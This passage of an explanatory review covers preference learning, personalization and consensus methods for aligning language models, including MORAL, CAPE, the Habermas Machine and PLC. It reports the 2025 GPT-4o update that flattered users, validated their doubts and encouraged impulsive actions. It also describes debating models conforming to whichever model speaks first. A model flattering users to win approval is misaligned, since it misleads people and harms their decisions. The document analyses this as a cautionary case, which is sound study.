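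Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale:

| Task | Stored pool, chosen by uncertainty | Simulated events | Real interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small synthetic problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

For sepsis, using simulated events required about a third as many comparisons as using the stored pool, but three times as many as interacting with the environment, which was itself simulated. In a hospital, the extra questions would be worth asking to avoid trying untested treatments on patients. Clinicians could also judge synthetic cases instead of real patients' records.

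A language model can generate candidate single answers without a learned world model. A conversation also depends on how the user replies, so the developer would need a simulated user, whose errors would matter in the same way. *Learning Preferences without Interaction for Cooperative AI* considers people who can give a little feedback in advance but can't take part in training. In a cooperative cooking game, its method alternates between learning from that feedback and practicing in simulation.

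In any of these designs, the stored data affect which questions are worth asking. Chen (2026), in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, finds that targeted exploration helps most when the stored data are informative but leave biases or rare cases unresolved.

### Asking about trade-offs

When the objectives are already known, a person's choices only have to determine their weights. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) first infers a reward function from each group of demonstrations. It then trains a policy on a weighted sum of these rewards, asks a person to compare two of the policy's runs, and uses the answer to update a probability distribution over the weights.

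In one test, an agent had to rescue six lost people and spend time putting out a fire. After 25 comparisons, the agent trained with MORAL rescued an average of 5.76 people and spent 40 steps on the fire. A standard method that learned one reward from 1,000 comparisons rescued 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and the true reward for firefighting, so the two methods didn't start with the same information. Still, the test shows that few comparisons are needed when only the trade-off is unknown.

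A second test involved delivering packages, helping people and cleaning. With chosen questions, the policy's balance between these objectives got closer to the requested one as the number of questions rose. With random questions, 50 gave a worse result than 25. Even when 30% of the answers were random, chosen questions did slightly better than random questions without these errors. A program supplied all the answers, so the test didn't include the more systematic mistakes that people make.

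MORAL chooses questions by the smaller average probability, which can't distinguish a comparison between A and B from one between two copies of C. This measure worked in these tests, but information gain would be safer for language models because they often produce near-duplicates.

Peschl and colleagues also tried to corrupt the policy by always preferring the run that broke more vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training, because both sets of demonstrations avoided vases and no weighting of their rewards favored breaking vases. This protection works only if every component reward is safe. It would also block a legitimate value that no demonstrator had shown, however consistently people asked for it.

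### Learning the value systems of a society

In MORAL, one person chooses the balance for everyone. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a shared reward for each value and separate weights for each group of people.

Their method starts with stored comparisons, then repeatedly selects people at random and shows them runs from the current policies. Each person says which run better serves each value and which they prefer overall. The method assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, then updates the rewards, weights and policies.

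They tested it on 15 simulated firefighters, who valued professionalism and saving lives differently, and 28 simulated car users, who differed over reaching the destination, safety and comfort. The first number in each cell is the share of held-out choices that the learned values predicted correctly. The second is the hypervolume of the resulting policies, where higher is better:

| Method | Firefighters | Car |
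|---|---|---|
| Stored comparisons only | 91.5%; 0 | 77.1%; 0.475 |
| Online, groups assigned afterwards | 92.2%; 31.39 | 89.0%; 1.191 |
| Online, groups learned during training | 96.8%; 38.83 | 90.8%; 1.175 |
| Training on the true rewards | –; 40.52 | –; 1.233 |

With stored comparisons alone, the learned values predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' choices on held-out pairs but produced useless policies. Those pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so they didn't test the reward on the behavior optimization would produce. But the online methods also received more labels, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of better-chosen questions from that of extra data.

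The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and disagree mainly about its importance. It would struggle, for example, if they disagreed about whether naming toxic gases prevents harm. The number of values is another limit. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that most work in the field handles two to four objectives, while a well-known theory of basic human values would require ten.

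Random selection also gives small groups few questions. A group that makes up 2% of the population answers about 20 of every 1,000 questions. By the earlier formula, the standard error of the estimate of the group's preference on a value is then about 0.45, compared with 0.2 from 100 questions. Developers can ask more members of small groups, but first they have to know or infer who belongs to them.

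### Asking individual users

A developer can also learn each user's preferences separately. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method that asks a new user five questions before answering. CAPE learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, it may ask about formal definitions next if a user rejects a conversational tone, or about humor if the user likes that tone. It then predicts preferences it never asked about.

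On medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions, CAPE closed an average of 80.8% of the gap between a generic answer and one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. Assuming that every user had average preferences closed about 75.5% without asking anything, so CAPE's five questions added only about 5 percentage points. A model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions closed 68.5%, less than assuming average preferences did.

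Most of CAPE's advantage came from knowing which preferences go together. Choosing questions to suit each user, instead of randomly, saved about one question per person. The users were simulated, and their preferences were about things like tone and detail, so the results may not extend to contested moral values. People with unusual combinations of preferences may also get responses based on a stereotype of what they want, and Bose and colleagues warn that the learned correlations could reflect social biases.

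Asking for comparisons also burdens users. Puech (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, studies a tutor that shows two answers in different teaching styles and learns from each choice. Puech measures how far both answers fall short of the user's best option, since a student has to read the worse one too. The tutor starts with an estimate from earlier users' sessions, so it has less to learn from each new student. The students in this study were also simulated.

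Some systems learn a user's preferences without asking formal questions. *HyperTrace (2026)* tracks hypotheses about those preferences over repeated interactions. Because implicit feedback is noisy, *UPSHIFT (2026)* combines evidence from several interactions with the same user before adjusting the model's internal activations. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions (2026)*, a 4-billion-parameter model that learned from a user's messages beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. It could also reverse what it had learned when the preference changed. But a model that adapts this fast could also soon learn that a user likes flattery.

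### Approval is not the same as benefit

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 because the updated model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

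The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, while the user-rating reward is 2 points higher for the flattering answer. If the user-rating reward is added with a weight of 0.3, the candid answer leads by 0.4. At a weight of 0.6, it trails by 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the odds change from about 55 to 1 in favor of the candid answer to about 7 to 1 in favor of the flattering one.

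Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive user results, and its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a release.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish a test that removed only the user ratings, so it remains uncertain how much the ratings contributed. The case is stronger evidence that user approval can be a poor final check. The users judged new responses from the updated model, so neither stale responses nor old labels can explain their approval. OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This may help when people come to regret an answer, but they can also remain satisfied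 with bad advice. Developers therefore need evidence of benefit that doesn't depend on whether the user liked the answer.

### Who answers, and what their answers reveal

Voluntary ratings also overrepresent people who like to give them. Suppose 30% of users prefer flattering answers and rate 10% of what they see, while the other 70% prefer candid answers and rate 2%. About 68% of the ratings will come from the users who prefer flattery, and collecting more ratings won't change this. OpenAI's planned opt-in testing could produce more thoughtful feedback, but it has the same weakness. A random sample of users would help if enough of them responded.

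Choosing questions actively also gives each answer more influence. In the example with two weightings, a single answer raised the probability of one from 50% to 97%. People have little reason to mislead an assistant that adapts only to them, since they would get worse answers. But when many people share a policy, someone who mildly prefers caution could gain by always choosing the most cautious answer. Developers can limit how far one person's answers move the shared reward, but a strict limit also reduces the influence of people with sincere, strong preferences.

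The most informative questions can also be the most intrusive. In the earlier example, a religious user chose a religious reply 88% of the time and an atheist did so 12% of the time. If both types of user are equally common, seeing a user choose the religious reply once raises the probability that they are religious from 50% to 88%. Replacing names with random identifiers may not keep users anonymous, because a long history of choices could still identify someone.

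CAPE can update its estimate of a user on the user's own device, but Bose and colleagues warn that asking even a few questions creates privacy and security risks. They call for consent and careful removal of identifying details. Developers could delete the individual histories after fitting weights for each group, but they would then have to question people again if the groups or their values changed.

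## Consensus as an alternative to a stored reward

Instead of scoring answers with a reward learned from stored comparisons, a developer can look for answers that conflicting people or objectives can all accept. Researchers use the word "consensus" for three versions of this idea, and only one of them adds information about people:

| Meaning | What has to agree | New information about people |
|---|---|---|
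| Endorsement | People who read a statement and judge it | Opinions, ratings and objections |
| Simulated agreement | Language models playing characters | None |
| Reconciled objectives | Reward scores that training combines | None |

Simulated agreement and reconciled objectives may still improve a model by making better use of the data developers already have. But if a dataset never recorded how strongly a minority prefers an answer, neither a simulated dialogue between two copies of a language model nor an optimizer can recover that information.

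### Statements that people endorse

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that a group with differing opinions would approve of. Participants wrote their opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The model wrote candidate statements, and participants rated how good each one was and how much they agreed with it. The team used these ratings to train a reward model to predict each person's preferences. The finished system writes several candidates, predicts how much each group member will like each one, and picks the one with the highest combined score.

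The rule for combining scores can change which statement wins. Suppose four members of a group rate a statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth rates it 1, while all five rate a blander statement 5. The divisive statement wins on average score, 5.8 to 5, but ranking statements by their lowest score favors the bland one, 5 to 1.

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a model that had only been prompted for the task, and more than 65% of the time, to the best human-written opinion. When the team secretly left some members' opinions out of the input in another test, those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so the statements depended on what each person had written and weren't just pleasant generalities.

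*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which adds a round of criticism. Group members write opinions, and a language model drafts candidate statements. A reward model predicts how each member would rank these statements, and a simulated election picks the winner. Members then criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

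The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, so some of this fairly small advantage may come from better writing. Group members' views often moved closer together during the process, and the results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the British public.

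Both systems still use a stored reward, since they choose between candidates with a reward model trained on earlier ratings. But the people concerned then read the chosen statement and can reject it. They also write in their own words, so they can raise values that no candidate response expressed. A grieving user who wants a mention of faith can ask for one, even if the model writes only secular replies.

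The final statement keeps only a small part of this information. Training a model on the winning statements alone would lose the contrasts between members' opinions, because the procedure favors wording that avoids them. The opinions, criticisms and individual ratings are more useful as training data, especially if the records show who gave them.

### Fair statements without ratings

A vote between finished statements can't produce a fair one if all the candidates are unfair. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the language model writing the candidates controls which statements are put to a vote. Their method accounts for fairness at every token.

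They represent each person $i$ by a language model prompted with that person's written opinion. The probability $\pi_i$ that this model gives to a statement stands in for the person's approval. The method then searches for the statement that does best by the least satisfied person:

$$X^* = \arg\max_{X}\;\min_i\;\sum_t \log \pi_i(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

where $a_t$ is the statement's $t$-th token. In their example, one person favors solar power and another favors nuclear:

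| Ending to "We should…" | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose nuclear power | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| invest in clean energy, with solar first | 49% | 14% | 14% |
| invest in a diverse portfolio of clean energy | 56% | 63% | 56% |
| wait | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The method picks the diverse portfolio. Choosing one token at a time could miss such a statement, because a sentence may need a controversial opening before a qualification that both people accept. Blair and Larson therefore use beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step.

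Blair and Larson also offer a version that picks a statement at random, with probabilities that maximize the product of everyone's expected approval. Suppose two people approve only of statement A and a third approves only of B. If A has probability $p$, the product is $p^2(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 2/3$. The method therefore picks B a third of the time, in proportion to its support. They prove that no subgroup could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it as it liked. The guarantee covers only the statements under consideration, and a long statement has far too many possible wordings to list.

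They tested the single-statement version on three questions from the Habermas Machine's dataset. The score is the statement's perplexity for the least satisfied person, which is 1 divided by the typical probability of each token, so lower is better:

| Method | Perplexity for the least satisfied person |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Search four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four samples | 6.35 |
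| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

These results don't show that people would prefer the statements from beam search. The search optimized much the same quantity that the test measured, and both used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A different model wrote the original Habermas Machine's statements, so Llama would probably assign lower probability to their wording regardless of their content. Platitudes may also score well because they are easy to predict.

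Blair and Larson checked whether these probabilities track human judgments, using 42 people's opinions on abortion and each person's ratings of five statements. The correlation rose as the model received more of a person's opinion, but they describe it as somewhat low even with the full text. The method therefore uses real opinions but only estimates whether the people who hold them would endorse the result. Blair and Larson recommend treating its output as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision.

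### Language models that negotiate

Simulated agreement removes people from the process altogether. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by having it bargain with a copy of itself:

1. Each episode starts with one of 1,100 dilemmas and one of 25 pairs of opposed personas. One agent might want the cheapest option every time, while the other wants to spend heavily on quality.
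2. The agents take turns to propose solutions. Their instructions are to stay true to their own persona, take account of the other agent's aims, and promote "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.
3. After each round, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. They get at most seven rounds.
4. If they agree, the trained agent writes up the solution and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. If they don't, the reward is 0.
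5. The model runs eight negotiations for each dilemma, and training makes the dialogue from the better ones more likely.

The zero reward puts strong pressure on the agents to agree. If seven of the eight negotiations score 4 and one fails and scores 0, the average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. After training rescales the rewards, the failed negotiation gets about $-2.6$ and each successful one about $+0.4$. The penalty is the same whether the negotiation failed because an agent refused to compromise on principle or because the conversation was confused.

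GPT-5.2 compared the resulting model with the original and with one trained for Collective Agency without negotiation. Each figure is the win rate of the model named first:

| Comparison | Resolving conflicts | Collective Agency, conflict questions | Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation vs original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| No negotiation vs original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |
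| Negotiation vs no negotiation | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |

Training with negotiation improved the model's ability to resolve conflicts, while training for the same goal without negotiation reduced it. Scores on general tests of instruction-following, science and mathematics changed little. But the model trained with negotiation was also trained on dilemmas much like the test questions, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of negotiation from that of the dilemmas, personas or training algorithm.

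During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. This may reflect better negotiation, but Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that it could also reflect premature compromise. The starting rate of 91% is surprisingly high for personas designed to be diametrically opposed.

In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent prioritizes confidentiality and the other prioritizes justice. The trained model recommends guiding the client toward a voluntary confession. The advice is sensible, and GPT-5.2 preferred it to the original model's answer, but it avoids the dilemma, because the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice if the client refuses.

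This training adds no information about people's values, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the dilemmas and personas, and another AI model judged what counted as agreement and how good it was. The trained model may get better at mediating, which could help people who bring it a real disagreement, but it can't learn from these conversations how many people care more about confidentiality than justice.

Other methods use simulated agents to reinterpret stored data. In *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026), simulated personas debate why someone might have preferred one stored response to another, and the method distills their arguments into written principles. This improved predictions of people's choices on creative tasks, so debate can help a model use existing labels. However, the personas' reasons are still guesses about why people made those choices.

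Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, trained five agents on a stored collection of moral judgments, one each for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Their system splits the agents' answers into single moral claims and combines the agents' scores for each claim in 26 ways. It then keeps the claim closest to a human-written reference answer, which a deployed model would not have. This selection accounts for part of the reported improvement in matching reference answers.

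### Artificial agreement between agents

Simulated agents can also agree because they run on the same model, even when their prompts assign them different values. Sela (2026) tested this in *Preserving Disagreement* with a system called the AI Council. Three agents argue for three policy options. Seven others, each assigned a value such as security, risk tolerance or simplicity, then read the debate and rank the options independently.

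Sela ran 120 deliberations on child welfare and housing policy, some with one 7-billion-parameter model playing every agent and others with each of the seven evaluators running on a different model of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Agreement scores were lower when the evaluators ran on different models, falling from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. In votes, these scores mean that average support for the most popular option fell from about 5.6 to 4.5 of the seven evaluators on child welfare, and from about 4.5 to 3.4 on housing.

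Using different models instead of a single one also changed which housing policy won. Expanding public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations with a single model but 12 of 35 with different models, behind rent control with 15. The assigned values were the same throughout, so a policymaker who treated the single-model result as a compromise between security, risk and simplicity would mostly be relying on that model's tendency to choose public housing.

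Sela suggests two causes of artificial agreement: agents that share a model share its training and biases, and arguments in the debate can lead an agent to abandon its assigned values. In earlier versions of the system, even one relevant counter-argument could make the small models it used give up their position. When the experimenter instead asked them to check their own reasoning, they never changed their vote in 10 runs. Larger models may handle counter-arguments better.

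Using several models reduces artificial agreement but can create artificial disagreement. Three of the seven evaluators were assigned the same value, security, but behaved differently because they ran on different models. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how faithfully each evaluator reasoned from its value, without seeing the votes. For pairs of values that should conflict in theory, both sides reasoned faithfully only 55% of the time on child welfare and 45% on housing.

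Giving more weight to the more faithful evaluators reduced agreement on child welfare but appeared to increase it on housing, where the two most faithful perspectives both favored deregulation. Such weighting can therefore reduce a view's influence just because the model assigned to it reasons poorly.

The order in which agents speak also matters. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, choosing the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. Even so, pairs of models that answered independently agreed on their first verdict in 53% to 66% of cases.

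Claude and GPT-4.1 reached this immediate agreement 66% of the time. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could see its verdict, first-round agreement rose to nearly 90%. When GPT-4.1 went first, it was only about 40%. GPT-4.1 revised its initial verdict in just 3% of its debates with Claude when both models answered at the same time, but it readily conformed to Claude's verdict when it answered second.

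Sachdeva and van Nuenen instructed the models to change their verdict if necessary, but never solely to reach consensus. When the instructions gave consensus and correctness equal importance, all three models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. They ran each experiment once and note that newer models have overtaken the ones they tested, so the exact rates may be out of date. Their results still show that a developer can turn disagreement into agreement by changing which model speaks first. Anyone who uses simulated agreement as a training signal should at least repeat the simulation with different speaking orders and models.

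### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), a method in which negotiation takes place inside the optimizer, without conversation. PLC treats each objective as a player in a cooperative game. It addresses cases where the weighted gradients of helpfulness and harmlessness cancel and training stalls. A better policy may exist nearby, but reaching it could require a temporary loss on one objective. PLC allows that loss if the other objectives gain enough.

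Training starts like ordinary multi-objective RLHF, with a fixed reward model for each objective. A separate network then estimates the advantage $A_k$ of each token, which is how much better or worse than expected that token is for objective $k$. For any objective with a negative advantage, PLC computes the surplus that the other objectives would gain:

$$S_k = \sum_{j\ne k}\frac{w_j}{\lVert w_{-k}\rVert}\,A_j,$$

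where $w_j$ is the weight on objective $j$ and $\lVert w_{-k}\rVert$ is the length of the vector of all the weights except $w_k$. The surplus determines a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the penalty:

$$m_k = \begin{cases}\dfrac{2}{1+e^{S_k/\tau}} & \text{if } A_k<0 \text{ and } S_k\ge 0,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With no surplus, the mask is 1 and the objection counts in full. The mask approaches 0 as the surplus grows, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply it falls. PLC then trains the policy on the masked total, $\sum_k w_k m_k A_k$.

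Suppose a token that adds detail about toxic gases has an advantage of $+0.5$ for helpfulness and $-0.8$ for harmlessness, with equal weights of 0.5. The ordinary total is $0.25 - 0.40 = -0.15$, so training would make the token less likely. Under PLC with $\tau = 0.5$, the surplus is 0.5 and the mask on harmlessness is $2/(1+e) \approx 0.54$. The total becomes $0.25 - 0.54\times 0.40 \approx +0.03$, so training makes the token slightly more likely. With $\tau = 0.05$, the mask is about 0.0001 and harmlessness barely affects the total.

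This example shows two drawbacks. With only two objectives, the user's weights cancel out of the surplus, so a user who cares mostly about harmlessness gets the same mask as anyone else. The mask also depends only on the size of the gain, not the loss, so with $\tau = 0.05$ the token would still become more likely if its advantage for harmlessness were $-5$.

Tan and colleagues prove that PLC keeps updating the policy at a standoff where ordinary training would stall, and that the masked updates eventually settle. The second result assumes that all the advantages shrink to zero near the best policy. This assumption is doubtful when objectives conflict, because a gain of 0.5 on one and a loss of 0.5 on the other can balance indefinitely, leaving the mask active. They acknowledge that leniency might last too long in some settings and suggest phasing it out on a schedule.

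They tested PLC on HH-RLHF with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and equal weights. The baselines included Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and GAPO, which looks for updates that improve every objective at once. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the table gives means and standard deviations:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for harmlessness only | 3.57 ± 2.25 | 8.71 ± 1.66 | 6.13 ± 3.24 |
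| RLHF for helpfulness only | 5.79 ± 1.95 | 8.47 ± 2.78 | 7.13 ± 2.75 |
| Rewarded Soups | 4.03 ± 2.22 | 8.33 ± 2.42 | 6.18 ± 3.17 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 4.41 ± 2.26 | 8.56 ± 2.29 | 6.49 ± 3.08 |
| GAPO | 5.18 ± 2.01 | 8.87 ± 2.06 | 7.03 ± 2.75 |
| PLC | 5.71 ± 1.98 | 9.28 ± 1.58 | 7.49 ± 2.53 |

(The paper appears to have swapped the labels of the two single-objective methods, so this table assigns them by their scores.)

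The spreads measure variation between test prompts and are several times larger than PLC's lead of 0.46 over GAPO. With about 500 prompts, though, the standard error of each helpfulness or harmlessness mean is only about 0.1, so the lead probably isn't due to the choice of test prompts. The spreads don't include variation between training runs, which could matter more. In a separate test on humor and helpfulness, the combined reward was 2.72 at $\tau = 0.05$, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. This irregular pattern suggests a lot of noise. The paper's list of training settings gives $\tau = 0.5$, which had the lowest reward in that test.

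Training for helpfulness alone also had a higher average than every multi-objective baseline, so those baselines are fairly weak. The best evidence for the mask itself is that removing it, which turns PLC into ordinary weighted-sum training, made rewards level off well below those of the full method.

PLC generates new responses, but fixed proxy models supply all its rewards. The helpfulness and harmlessness models are both versions of GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. If they learned from people who wrongly considered a detailed warning harmful, PLC will weigh that mistake as if it were a legitimate interest. The method changes how training resolves conflicts between scores, but not how accurately the scores reflect what people value.

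### Majorities that override minorities

A group can reach "consensus" by outvoting or ignoring the people who disagree. PLC would carry this risk if its objectives represented groups of people, though Tan and colleagues do not use it that way. Suppose three groups have equal weights, and a response has an advantage of $+0.2$ for two of them and $-2$ for the third. Ordinary weighted training would discourage the response because the weighted total is $-0.53$. With $\tau = 0.05$, PLC shrinks the third group's negative advantage by more than 99%, which raises the total to $+0.13$ and encourages the response.

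Averaging stored labels can have a similar effect. In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues estimate a consensus from several people's labels on each pair of responses. Suppose two labelers consider response A clearly better, two consider it slightly better, and one considers B clearly better. The initial consensus is the median, "A is slightly better", and the next step gives the dissenter's label zero weight because it is too far from that consensus. A later step includes all the labels again, but weights them by how close each person is to the consensus. This is reasonable if the dissenter clicked the wrong button, but the calculation is the same if the dissenter belongs to a minority with different values.

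Defenders of consensus can reply that it doesn't require majority rule. A system can choose the statement that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, or give each view a share of the outcome proportional to its support. Tessler and colleagues also found that successful group statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. Nash learning, by comparison, limits how much average utility a group can lose, but it can still always choose the majority's answer.

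Protecting the least satisfied person gives that person something close to a veto. If someone rejects every statement that mentions a tax increase, the rule may select a statement about "fair funding" that is too vague to act on. Random selection avoids the veto but may be unacceptable for a question that needs one consistent answer, such as whether an assistant should report a crime.

### Agreement that hides dissent

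People can endorse the same sentence for incompatible reasons. Two people may both agree that an assistant should "handle dangerous information responsibly", although one wants it to explain how bleach can produce toxic gases and the other wants it to refuse. Their ratings would show complete agreement, but a model trained on the sentence would have to guess whether to explain or refuse.

The usual reply is that this problem comes from vague statements and that a good procedure can detect it. Organizers could ask group members to apply the statement to specific cases, then check whether they still agree. They could also publish a minority statement and the full spread of ratings next to the consensus. The Habermas Machine's round of criticism should also help if members notice the ambiguity and have time to object.

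The problem is harder to fix with simulated agents. An agent has no interests that a bad compromise would harm, so it has no reason to raise the issue again. A developer can instruct it to keep objecting, but then the instruction determines how much it objects.

### Fair procedures and harmful values

Even a perfectly fair procedure among real people may produce a bad result if the participants' values are harmful. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that negotiating standards among such people "risks endorsing those values through the procedure itself." Where bribery is normal, for example, a group might sincerely agree that an assistant should help arrange informal payments.

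Kazeev and Phan propose that an AI system should aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which no consensus should override. Each limit can be checked against something other than approval, such as forecasting scores for accuracy. Within these limits, they leave a wide range of trade-offs to people's different values. Under this proposal, a group could decide how blunt a warning about bleach should be, but not that mixing it with vinegar is safe.

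One reply is that the procedure should include everyone it affects. Officials who agree to take bribes have left out the people who pay them, and if those people had a say, a rule that protects the least satisfied person would probably block the agreement. But this protects only the people who take part. Future generations can't take part, and a group may also agree to treat outsiders badly.

Another reply is that somebody has to choose the floor, and people disagree about that too. Lawfulness is the most contentious part, since laws can be unjust. Kazeev and Phan say that their lawfulness principle concerns predictable, impartial rules and doesn't endorse every statute. They also accept that some governments require AI models to affirm particular claims, and that a developer there may have to either give up honesty or leave the market. Choosing a floor therefore settles some questions before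 the consensus procedure begins, and the people who choose it need a justification that doesn't depend on the procedure.
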